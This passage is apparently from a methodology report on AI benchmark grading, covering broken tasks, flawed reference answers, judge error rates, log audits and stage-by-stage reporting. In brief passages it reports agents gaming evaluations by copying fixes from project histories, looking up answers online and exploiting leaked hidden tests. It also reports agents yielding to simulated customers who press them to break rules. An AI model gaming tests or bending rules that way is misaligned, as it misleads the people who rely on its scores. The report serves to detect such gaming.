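OpenAI's estimate of about 30% lies between the two. The reviews differed most on how many tasks had tests that cover too little of the requested feature, a fault that can cause false passes. This fault was the engineers' most common choice for 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, while the agents identified it in 4.1%.

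Models can pass some broken tasks. A model with a score of 80.3% passed about 587 tasks, but by the engineers' count only 482 weren't broken, so it must have passed at least 105 broken ones. It may have passed some of these through weak tests or lucky guesses, and others by copying. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark after finding that some models took solutions from the projects' histories.

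The exact share of broken tasks is uncertain. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter hadn't flagged, so both may have missed some broken ones. The post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* estimates, from one person's audit of the whole set, that 15–24% of tasks are unsolvable. Unsolvable tasks are only some of the broken ones, because a task with weak tests is broken but can be easy to pass.

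Benchmark designers can repair such faults instead of abandoning the benchmark. For version 2.1 of Terminal-Bench (2026), which tests how well agents use a computer's command line, the developers changed 28 tasks. Models then passed some of these tasks for the first time, and no task in the benchmark remained unsolved.

### Wrong reference answers

A grader can also have a sensible rule but a wrong reference answer. This is common in text-to-SQL benchmarks, where a system translates a question into SQL, a language for querying databases. The grader runs the system's query and a human-written reference query, then compares their results. If the reference is wrong, a correct query fails, and a query with the same mistake passes.

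Jin and Zhu (2026), in *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, audited two widely used benchmarks and found errors in 263 of 498 BIRD Mini-Dev examples (52.8%) and in 76 of the 121 Spider 2.0-Snow examples with public reference queries (62.8%). One BIRD question is about pupils in grades 1 to 12, but its reference query also counts kindergarten. A Spider 2.0-Snow question is about the weather near a certain point, but its reference query swaps the longitude and latitude.

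An AI agent first looked for errors by running test queries on the databases. Two of the researchers then checked every example it flagged, and the whole team discussed any disagreements. They also looked for similar mistakes in other examples. The error totals include ambiguous questions as well as wrong queries, and ambiguity was at least part of the problem in 78 of the 263 faulty BIRD examples. An ambiguous question can still cause false failures, since a system may choose a reasonable interpretation that differs from the annotator's.

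Jin and Zhu took 100 random examples from BIRD's larger development set, corrected 48 of them and reran 16 text-to-SQL systems to measure the effect on scores. The table shows some of the largest changes.

| System | Original rank | Corrected rank | Relative change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contextual-SQL | 1 | 7 | Fell |
| OpenSearch-SQL | 2 | 11 | Fell |
| GSR | 4 | 13 | +3% |
| GenaSQL | 6 | 1 (tied) | +27% |
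| CHESS | 7 | 1 (tied) | +31% |
| MAC-SQL | 14 | 5 | +29% |

CHESS's score rose from 62% to 81%. On average, a system gained 16.4 examples that the old grader had marked wrong and lost 8.0 that it had marked correct. Some of the losses occurred because systems had made the same mistakes as the annotators. For example, SFT CodeS-15B had counted duplicates on two questions where the reference query also counted them.

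The rankings before and after the corrections had a correlation of only 0.32, on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. The exact ranks are unreliable because each example is worth one percentage point, and a few points can separate many systems. Jin and Zhu also rewrote 19 of the questions, so some of the improvement may come from clearer wording rather than fairer grading. Even so, a system's original rank was a poor guide to its performance on the corrected examples.

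### Why judge errors matter more as systems improve

A grader that makes mistakes at a constant rate becomes less informative about failures as the systems it grades improve. A weak system produces many wrong outputs, so most of its rejected outputs are wrong. That share falls as wrong outputs become rarer and there are more right ones that the grader could reject by mistake.

Zhang and colleagues express this with a standard formula from medical testing. They apply it to Lean translations that compile:

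share of rejections that are real errors = e(1 − m) / (e(1 − m) + (1 − e)f)

Here e is the share of a system's compiling translations that are unfaithful, m is the share of unfaithful translations that the judge accepts, and f is the share of faithful translations that it rejects. The numerator is the share of compiling translations that the judge correctly rejects, and the denominator is the share that it rejects in total.

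The next table applies the formula to 1,000 compiling translations, with f and m both at 10%.

| Unfaithful translations | Rejected correctly | Rejected by mistake | Rejections that are real errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 (30%) | 270 | 70 | 79% |
| 100 (10%) | 90 | 90 | 50% |
| 10 (1%) | 9 | 99 | 8% |

With this judge, the measured error rate would be 34% for the weakest of these systems, close to the true 30%, but 10.8% for the strongest, more than ten times the true rate. Further improvement would hardly change the measured rate, because the judge would wrongly mark 10% of even a perfect system's translations as errors.

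False passes, by contrast, make up a larger share of passes when most translations are unfaithful. If 900 of the 1,000 translations were unfaithful, the judge would accept 90 of them and 90 of the 100 faithful ones, so half of the passes would be wrong. Designers should therefore worry most about false passes when scores are low and about false failures when scores are high.

Zhang and colleagues' results for GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 fit this pattern. The judge, an older model called GPT-5.2, rejected 54 of the two models' translations that compiled, 25 from Astra and 29 from Opus. Zhang and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 review these rejections with access to Lean, and then had GPT-6.1 Sol check the review. According to the review, only 4 of the 54 rejections (7%) were due to translation errors, one by Astra and three by Opus. Another 32 were due to mistakes by the judge, 11 to faulty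 textbook statements, and 7 to one or both of these two causes. By contrast, 81% of the rejected translations from the study's weaker GPT-5.2 agent contained real errors.

The count of 4 isn't exact. When Zhang and colleagues tried the same review on translations that people had already judged, it missed about one error in six. Opus was also reviewing its own work. But for nine pairs of translations that GPT-5.2 had graded differently, Lean proved the two statements equivalent, a result that doesn't depend on either reviewer. In one case, GPT-5.2 had given essentially identical translations 10 and 2 out of 10. The review covered only rejected translations, so it can't show how many errors the judge had accepted.

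A judge with constant error rates would still rank systems correctly on average, because the share of compiling translations it accepts would be:

accepted share = m + (1 − f − m)s

In this formula, s is the share of translations that are faithful. With f and m at 10%, a true difference of 10 points between two systems would be measured as 8, but their order would stay the same. However, error rates may differ between systems. GPT-5.2 tended to reject correct translations written in an unusual way, which would penalise a system that often writes that way. Error rates measured for a judge on last year's models may therefore not apply to this year's.

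### Testing a grader with known answers

Benchmark designers can find some grading faults before testing any AI system by submitting work whose correct score they know. *BIABench* (2026), which tests agents on the analysis of biological images, does this with reference files and empty folders. On every task with a reference file, submitting that file scored about 1.0, which rules out a grader that rejects its own reference answer. An empty folder scored 0 on every task, so no grader gives credit for doing nothing.

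These checks take little effort and still catch faults in recent benchmarks. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports that an empty submission scored 0.645 out of 1 on ComtradeBench. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability* (2026) describes a run on WildClawBench in which an agent had to summarise a chapter but stopped after reading it. The grader gave the submission a perfect score, even though the benchmark's validity check had marked it as invalid.

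Passing both checks doesn't show that a grader can detect a plausible mistake. To test this, designers need submissions with deliberate, realistic mistakes, such as a reference program with one condition removed. Zhu and colleagues give the example of a function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. A program that always returns zero would pass a test that uses only negative numbers. Jin and Zhu dealt with a similar problem in six of BIRD's examples by adding records to the databases so that wrong queries no longer produced the right results.

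A grader can also stop working after release. In OSWorld, a benchmark of general computer use, Zhu and colleagues found that 13 of the 46 tasks in the Chrome section had broken because websites had changed. This lowered one agent's score on that section by 28 percentage points. Regularly resubmitting a known correct solution would reveal such faults.

### Auditing passes and failures

Known submissions can test only the mistakes that designers think of, so people also need to review a sample of real outputs. Many audits review only failures. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026), for example, examined 150 failed runs from five benchmarks to separate real failures from grading errors and broken tasks. It notes that this method can't reveal false passes. A series of such audits could make a benchmark more lenient without making it more accurate, because every correction would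 raise scores.

Reviewers can adjust a grader's score for both kinds of error by checking random samples of its passes and failures. Suppose a grader passes 60 of 100 outputs. Reviewers check 30 of the passes and find that 2 are wrong, which suggests about 4 false passes among the 60. They also check 20 of the 40 failures and find that 4 are correct, which suggests about 8 false failures. The adjusted estimate is 60 − 4 + 8 = 64 correct outputs. With samples this small the adjustment is rough, but it shows which kind of error is more common.

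The human audits of Lean translations show why an audit should sample both accepted and rejected answers. Reviewers agreed with almost all of the two-judge rule's acceptances but overturned about a fifth of its rejections, which an audit of accepted translations alone would have missed.

Automatic rules can direct reviewers to the most suspicious cases. *OmniStepBench* (2026) describes a model judge that sometimes gave credit for empty outputs or missing files. Fixed rules now flag such scores, and a judge from a different model family decides whether the evidence supports them. This helps catch obvious false passes, but it can only lower scores, so it can't replace an audit of failures.

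### Reading run logs

An agent's final output is often not enough to tell whether it was graded fairly. A log of the run records the agent's instructions, its actions and the responses it received. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues argue that evaluators should examine these logs routinely (*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, 2026). They cite agents that looked up the answers online, and a scoring bug in METR's HCAST tasks that lowered Claude Sonnet 4.5's result by 16%.

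Their main example is again the airline part of τ-bench, which had many false failures as well as false passes. They looked for tasks that almost every agent failed, or that stronger agents failed more often than weaker ones. Two language models then read the logs without seeing the benchmark's verdicts and judged whether each attempt should have passed, and the researchers checked the results by hand. They found faults in 25 of the 50 tasks. Nine contradicted the airline's rules, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had errors in the database or the grading.

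Kirgis and colleagues measured how often 13 models would succeed in all of five attempts at a task. The average was 20.8% on all 50 tasks and 40.0% on the 25 sound ones, which implies 1.6% on the faulty ones. The manual check shows that those tasks were faulty. The higher average doesn't show this, because removing tasks that nearly every model fails raises an average even if those tasks are merely hard. For the same reason, it doesn't mean that the models would have passed 40% of the faulty tasks after repairs.

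In 13 of the sound tasks, the simulated customer presses the agent to break the rules. The logs also show that GPT-4 Turbo gave in about four times as often as Gemini 2.5 Flash, although the two had similar success rates over five attempts.

Kirgis and colleagues recommend four steps:

- Decide what the analysis is meant to establish. Finding a rare disaster requires a search that misses very little, while estimating how common a behaviour is requires labels with few errors of either kind.
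- Check that the logs include everything needed to judge the behaviour, such as the full instructions.
- Write a precise rule for labelling the behaviour and compare the labels with human judgments on logs that were not used to write the rule.
- Compare how often the behaviour occurs in passed and failed runs. If agents cheated only in runs that failed, cheating did not inflate the score.

Language models usually have to read the logs because there are too many for people, and those models make mistakes too. Kirgis and colleagues argue that spotting a particular behaviour in a finished log is much easier than completing the task. That is plausible, but it needs testing for each behaviour, so the human comparison in the third step is essential.

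Checking runs for grading problems need not take long. *UserSWE* (2026), a benchmark of coding agents that talk to simulated users, reports that reading the logs takes about one working day after each batch of runs. New kinds of problem go on a list, which now has 13 items, and an AI agent checks the runs against it. The items include hidden tests that leaked to the coding agent and fixes that it found in the project's history. A flagged run keeps its score unless the problem changed the verdict, so a coding agent that tried to cheat but was blocked can still have a valid result.

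## How to report results stage by stage

Even with an accurate grader, a designer still has to decide which results to publish and how to calculate them. The following procedure would have exposed most of the misleading scores described so far:

1. Before testing any system, name the stages and write down what counts as passing each one, including any limits on time and memory.
2. Choose the headline score, also before testing. It should normally be the joint rate for correctness, which is the share of all assigned tasks that end with a right result.
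3. Keep every assigned task in the denominator, even if the system submitted nothing.
4. Record the first stage at which each attempt failed.
5. Count abstentions (tasks the system declined) and infrastructure failures (such as a lost connection) separately from crashes and wrong results.
6. Publish the counts for each stage, with the joint and conditional rates.
7. Say how uncertain the rates are.
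8. Release the outcome of every attempt at every task.

Existing benchmarks often leave such details out. Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, checked 72 settings across eight cybersecurity benchmarks, including how each benchmark treats unreadable answers. They could not reproduce 44 of these settings from the documentation alone.

### A full results table

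The invented systems A, B and C can illustrate the procedure on a set of tasks that all have an answer. They have as many right and silently wrong results as before, but this time B and C don't submit a program for every task, and B loses five tasks to a server fault.

| System | Right | Silently wrong | Crashed | Out of time | Declined | Infrastructure failure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
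| A | 45 | 53 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| B | 52 | 18 | 15 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 100 |
| C | 18 | 2 | 15 | 5 | 60 | 0 | 100 |

Each task is counted in exactly one column, so the counts add up to 100. The "right" column shows how much useful work a system did, and the "silently wrong" column shows how many errors its users would have to find for themselves. The next two columns help developers choose what to fix. More time could rescue at most 5 of B's tasks. Fixing its crashes could rescue up to 15, but perhaps fewer, because a program that crashes can also contain a mistake that would have made its result wrong.

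C failed to solve 82 tasks, but the "declined" column shows that it declined 60 of them, and it gave a wrong result on only 2. If some tasks had no answer, declining those would be correct, and the table would need another column for justified abstentions. B solved 52 tasks, and the infrastructure column shows that it would have solved between 52 and 57 if the server had worked.

The designer can then calculate the rates from the counts:

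| System | Submitted | Ran | Correct (headline) | Ran among submitted | Correct among ran |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 98% | 45% | 98% | 46% |
| B | 85% | 70% | 52% | 82% | 74% |
| C | 35% | 20% | 18% | 57% | 90% |

The first three columns are joint rates, measured over all tasks, and the largest drop between them shows where a system loses the most tasks. System A loses the most between running and being correct, while system C loses the most before submitting a program. The last two columns are conditional rates, measured only over tasks that reached the previous stage. They show, for example, that C's programs crash more often than B's, which the "ran" column can't show because C declined so many tasks.

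Real conditional rates can differ just as much from the headline success rate. *From Evidence to Action* (Lin, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that must gather evidence before they act, for instance by confirming that a charge is a duplicate before refunding it. On single-action tasks, Claude Opus 5 in Anthropic's Claude Code succeeded every time it acted after completing the required checks. But it succeeded on only 60.3% of all single-action tasks, largely because it often acted too early.

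Some useful measures overlap, so they don't belong in a table that adds up to 100%. On Lin and colleagues' tasks with a fixed chain of actions, one agent based on GLM-5.2 lacked some required evidence for an action in 80.3% of runs and left the work partly finished in 33.3%. These figures add up to more than 100% because both problems can occur in the same run.

Publishing more numbers could let developers pick the most flattering one. For example, RedSage-Bench, one of the benchmarks in Berriche and colleagues' audit, reports three metrics for the same responses without naming a main one. Primus-Merged, a small cybersecurity model, scored 0.3% on a metric that requires an exact match and 80.0% on one that requires only the beginning to match.

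Choosing the headline score in advance removes much of this freedom. *ETA* (2026), a study of agents for embodied tasks such as controlling a robot, requires researchers to fix the main metric's denominator and the rules for excluding runs before they see any results. It also forbids replacing the main metric with a stage rate. A developer could still advertise A's 98% execution rate, but readers could see the 45% beside it in the table.

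Publishing a stage rate may also turn it into a target. The Lean experiments showed that compiler feedback can raise the compile rate while producing many more unfaithful translations. Keeping the rate private wouldn't prevent this, since developers can measure it themselves. Leaderboards can reduce the incentive by ranking only by the headline score. The silent-failure column will show whether a higher execution rate came with more wrong results.

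### Which attempts count

The choice of denominator can greatly change a score. One task in the cybersecurity audit is to identify the type of weakness behind a software vulnerability. The benchmark scored only the responses that its software could read. Only two of Gemma-4's 1,000 responses were readable, and both were right, so it scored 100%. Its joint rate, which counts all 1,000 responses, was 0.2%.

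This was an extreme case, but the same kind of rule affected nearly every model on a task in another benchmark that asks for a vulnerability's severity. When Berriche and colleagues kept the unreadable answers and gave them the worst possible mark, the scores of nine of the ten models fell, by a median of 55.9 points and a maximum of 85.4.

Comparing percentages with different denominators can also give a false impression of a model's relative abilities. Gemma-4 scored 9.5% on SecEval, a general test of security knowledge that counts every question. It appeared to be 90.5 points better at identifying weaknesses because that score left out some questions. With every question counted in both, it scored 0.2% on identifying weaknesses and 9.5% on SecEval.

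Both of those scores are weak evidence of what Gemma-4 knew. After Berriche and colleagues standardised the prompts, output limits and the way answers were read, the model scored 70.9% at identifying weaknesses and 78.3% on SecEval. The 0.2% was accurate as a joint rate for the original test, but reporting the 998 unreadable responses separately would have shown readers that the problem was probably the format.

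Infrastructure failures need their own column for the same reason. SecEval limited responses to five tokens (short pieces of text), but the service hosting GPT-5.4 required a limit of at least 16, so every request failed. The scoring software then found a few matching letters in the error messages and gave the model 0.3%. With a limit of 16 tokens, GPT-5.4 scored 81.4%.

Whether a failed run should count against a system depends on what caused it. If the testing equipment failed, the designer should normally repeat the run. If the agent ran out of time or memory in a working environment, it failed under the stated conditions. *Accelerate Bench* (2026), which tests agents that make programs faster, follows this rule and publishes a full account of its runs. For its eight main agents, it reports 768 scored runs and 341 others that ended because of service or infrastructure faults. Four more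 ended with an unclear error, and in another four the grader failed or its result was missing. A further 65 were valid but surplus, because the designers kept only the three most recent valid runs for each agent and task, whatever their scores.

Repeating runs because the answer was poor would seriously inflate the score. An agent that succeeds on 40% of independent attempts would score 78% if only the best of three counted. The *Power Systems Agent Benchmark* (2026) therefore repeats only runs that failed because of infrastructure problems, and reports its results with and without the repeats.

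An agent can also cause what looks like an infrastructure failure. In *InfraBench* (2026), agents repair computer networks and servers, and an agent might damage the system so badly that the grader can't run. The benchmark scores such an attempt as zero and lists it as uncovered. Otherwise, an agent could get another attempt by breaking its environment.

Timeouts should count as failures but be reported separately from wrong answers, because they depend on a time limit the designer chose. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that more than half of the failed attempts on Terminal-Bench 2.1 ended in a timeout. The share ranged from 18% to 68% depending on the harness, the software that connects a model to its tools. GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher with OpenAI's Codex harness than with one called Terminus-2. Extending the time limit by a factor of up to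 32 closed most of this gap, so the gap came mainly from a difference in speed.

Some runs may remain unscored even after repeats. Lin and colleagues report the share that they did score:

coverage = scored runs / planned runs

Coverage was 100% in Lin and colleagues' main experiment, but infrastructure failures in a follow-up left 194 of 1,980 runs unscored, for coverage of 90.2%. The two Qwen agents each had only one complete set of matched tasks left, so the researchers gave no accuracy for them. Designers should report coverage for each system, because the overall figure doesn't show how unevenly the losses fell. *Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents* (2026) similarly lists repeated, unmeasured and excluded runs for each configuration.

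Another option is to exclude the unscored runs, as *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026) does for infrastructure failures. The rule made no difference to its published results, because all 16 models had valid grades on all 555 tasks. A benchmark that loses runs should still report the score over all planned runs beside the adjusted one. For system B, these would be 52% (52 of 100) and 55% (52 of 95).

### Why crashes and wrong answers need separate columns

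Reporting crashes and wrong answers in one column would make a result in Kothari's ArrivalBench, a benchmark of data pipelines, easy to misread. A warning about late and repeated data reduced Claude Sonnet 5's silent failure rate from 48.2% to 10.5%. But its crash rate rose from 9.0% to 37.0%, and its total failure rate fell only from 51.0% to 44.0%.

The silent failure and crash rates don't add up to the total failure rate because Kothari left crashed programs out of the denominator for silent failures. The next table uses all 200 programs in each condition as the denominator, with counts calculated from the crash and total failure rates.

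| Outcome across all tests | Without the warning | With the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Crashed at least once | 18 (9%) | 74 (37%) |
| Never crashed but gave a wrong table | 84 (42%) | 14 (7%) |
| Right every time | 98 (49%) | 112 (56%) |

The warning therefore led to 70 fewer silent failures but only 14 more correct programs. Crashes made up most of the difference. With the warning, Sonnet usually added the database rule against duplicates described earlier, and violations of such rules rose from 17 to 71.

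How much the warning helps depends on how much harm each kind of failure does. Someone notices a crash at once, but a wrong revenue total may go unnoticed for months. If a crash does one unit of harm and a silent failure does w units, the total harm is 18 + 84w without the warning and 74 + 14w with it. The warning therefore reduces harm whenever w is greater than 0.8. It helps a company that can easily restart a crashed pipeline much more than one that needs uninterrupted service.

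Another instruction had a similar effect on silent failures but a much better overall result. Kothari told the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 how to organise its pipelines, without mentioning late or repeated data. Its silent failure rate fell from 52.2% to zero, its crash rate barely changed (30.5% to 32.0%), and its total failure rate fell from 67.5% to 32.0%. The silent failures mostly became correct results. Readers can't distinguish this outcome from Sonnet's by looking at the silent failure rate alone, or at a column that counts every failure in the same way.

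### Ways to combine stages

If every stage is simply pass or fail, the joint rate is the natural way to combine them. If stages can earn partial marks, you have to choose a rule for combining them. In the following invented example, three reports have marks from 0 to 1 for preparing the data, doing the calculation and writing up the result. The gate gives zero to any stage marked below 0.5 and to every stage after it, then averages the three marks.

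| Report | Data | Calculation | Write-up | Average | Product | Gate | Weakest link |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.24 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Y | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.34 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Z | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.53 | 0.09 | 0.33 | 0.30 |

The average gives X the same score as Y, which hides X's bad calculation. The gate ignores everything after the first failure, so Z beats X even though Z's write-up is much worse. The weakest link, which SCIRIGOR uses for scientific claims, doesn't show how many stages are weak and gives X and Z the same score.

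The product also doesn't show which stage was weak, and it depends on how many stages the designer divides the work into. Ten stages with marks of 0.9 each give a product of 0.35. If the designer splits one of them into two stages that each get 0.9, the product falls to 0.31, although the work is the same. The chain formula doesn't have this problem, because its product is the actual share of tasks that passed every stage.

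The best way to combine stage scores depends on how people will use the work. If one bad stage makes a report useless, the lowest stage score is a suitable overall score. An average makes sense only if the parts are useful separately. *PAPERBENCHX* (2026), which tests whether AI can reproduce scientific studies, reports both the average partial score on all 93 tasks and the share of tasks with a score above 0.9. Publishing the score for each stage also lets readers apply a different rule.

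The way a benchmark averages task scores can also change the order of systems on a leaderboard. When Lin and colleagues weighted every task equally, Qwen3.8 in its own harness scored 66.0% and GPT-5.6 in Codex scored 65.4%. When they weighted the five task types equally, GPT-5.6 led 67.5% to 67.4%. Both differences are too small to mean much.

Any of these rules can penalise an unusual but valid method if the stages are defined too narrowly. In *Guardian Agent Bench*, Naik, Xu and colleagues (2026) required an agent's actions to match a reference sequence. They removed tasks with several equally valid sequences because grading them was inconsistent. Removing these tasks makes the remaining grades clearer, but the benchmark doesn't measure how agents do on tasks that allow more than one approach.

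Lin and colleagues instead specified the facts that an agent must establish and let it find them in any valid way. They tested their grader on altered records of runs. At first, it rejected four valid alternatives because it mishandled dates. Once repaired, it accepted all 175 alternative ways of establishing the evidence and still rejected all 50 records with evidence that was out of date or about the wrong thing. Designers who define stages by what an agent must achieve should likewise test their graders with valid alternatives.

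When the way an agent reaches its answer matters, a report should score it separately from correctness. In *Process Evaluation for Agentic Systems*, Gritta, Paul and colleagues (2026) scored research agents against checklists of recommended steps. On a question about points in a Formula 1 race, GPT-4.1 gave the right answer but scored 84 out of 100 on the checklist because it didn't use the code tool for the final sum. GPT-4.1-mini scored 97 but gave the wrong answer. A combined score would have hidden both results, and a checklist pass mark above 84 would have rejected the right answer.

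### How uncertain the rates are

A conditional rate can be much less certain than the headline because it covers fewer tasks. C was right on 18 of the 20 tasks where its program ran. The usual formula for a 95% confidence interval is:

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

With p = 0.9 and n = 20, this formula gives an interval of 77% to 103%, but a rate can't exceed 100%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns that formulas based on the central limit theorem are unreliable for benchmarks with fewer than a few hundred tasks. The Wilson interval works better with small samples and gives 70% to 97% here.

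The usual formula also fails when a system makes no errors, because the interval then has no width. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures on n independent tasks is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives an approximate upper bound:

p ≈ 3/n

For Kothari's 40 tasks, this gives the bound of about 7.5% mentioned earlier.

The n in this formula is the number of tasks, not runs. Using all 200 programs, five for each task, would give a bound of 1.5%, which is too low because programs for the same task often share a mistake, as when Mehta's coding agents misread a bug report five times. Repeated runs show how consistent a system is on a task, but they can't substitute for testing it on more tasks.

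Kothari's intervals account for this by resampling whole tasks. The method, called a bootstrap, draws 40 tasks at random from the original 40, allowing repeats, and keeps all the runs for each task together. It then recalculates the rate. After 10,000 repetitions of both steps, the middle 95% of the rates form the interval.

Comparisons between systems are more precise when they use the results for each task. The Wilson intervals for the headline scores are 36–55% for A and 42–62% for B, which overlap widely, but the strength of the evidence depends on how often only one system was right. If B solved every task that A did and seven more, equally good systems would produce such a one-sided result only about once in 64 times. But if B alone solved 27 tasks and A alone solved 20, the same seven-point difference could easily be luck. *ETA* recommends publishing all four counts: both right, both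 wrong, only A right, and only B right.

The number of tasks needed for a reliable comparison varies greatly. *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?* (Huang, 2026) used completed results to test whether part of a benchmark would have led to the same choice between two agents as the full benchmark. Huang allowed a rate of at most 5% for each kind of wrong decision and required a decision in at least 75% of comparisons. The tasks also had to cover every main group.

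On AppWorld, where agents use everyday apps, 15% of the tasks were enough to tell which agent scored higher. τ-bench required 25% and SWE-bench Verified required 90%. On the related SWE-bench Lite, even 95% left too many comparisons undecided. Huang counted the undecided comparisons in the denominator because a method that decides only easy comparisons can have a low error rate, just as C has a high conditional rate.

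### Releasing the results for each task

Outside readers cannot make any of these checks if a benchmark publishes only totals. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) recommends one plain table with a row for each agent and task, giving the model, harness, outcome and date. For a benchmark with several stages, the table should also record each run separately, with its result at every stage, the first failure and any infrastructure fault. It should include the benchmark's version too, because the repairs to Terminal-Bench changed some agents' scores by up to 12 points.

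Keeping the original responses is even more useful. Berriche and colleagues could recalculate Gemma-4's 100% score as 0.2% without running the model again because they had stored its output. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) shows that it is practical to share such data on a large scale. Its archive, OpenEval, has more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models.

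Publishing questions and answers makes it easier for them to enter training data. A designer who needs to keep the tasks secret can release each task's identifier and stage results without its text. Readers can then check the rates and compare systems, but they have to trust the designer's graders.

The amount of extra work depends on the kind of check. Recording execution success takes almost none, and even ArrivalBench's repeated tests take little computation once the programs exist. Regrading 200 programs, with seven or eight tests each, took 230 seconds on one processor core and required no language model.

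Judging every step of a long investigation takes much more computation. In Gritta and colleagues' study, a language model had to read the whole record of a run. For the Formula 1 question, that record was more than 400,000 tokens long for GPT-4.1 and about 750,000 for GPT-4.1-mini. The study covered only 20 questions. A benchmark with thousands of runs could judge every step in a random sample and use automatic checks for the rest.

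### When one number is enough

The headline score is enough when readers care only about the final result, the grader covers everything that matters to them, and every kind of failure does them about the same harm. Proving theorems that people have already stated in Lean comes close to meeting these conditions, because failed attempts are obvious and the share of theorems proved is a fair summary. A developer choosing between two versions of a program may also need only the joint rate, if silent failures are no worse than crashes.

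Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *An End-to-End Agent Auditing Engine*, compared nine harnesses on 23 benchmarks with the same model. Average correctness ranged from about 0.42 to 0.77, and they argue that planning, tool use and efficiency separated the harnesses more clearly than correctness did. But a difference of about 35 points in correctness is large, and measures on different scales can't be compared by their ranges alone. Someone who wants as many right answers as possible could choose a harness by correctness. The other measures would help someone who also has to pay for the runs or find out why they fail.

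A single number still needs a clear denominator, a count of tasks and runs, and an interval. "52 of 100 assigned tasks, one run each, 95% interval 42–62%" fits on one line of a leaderboard.
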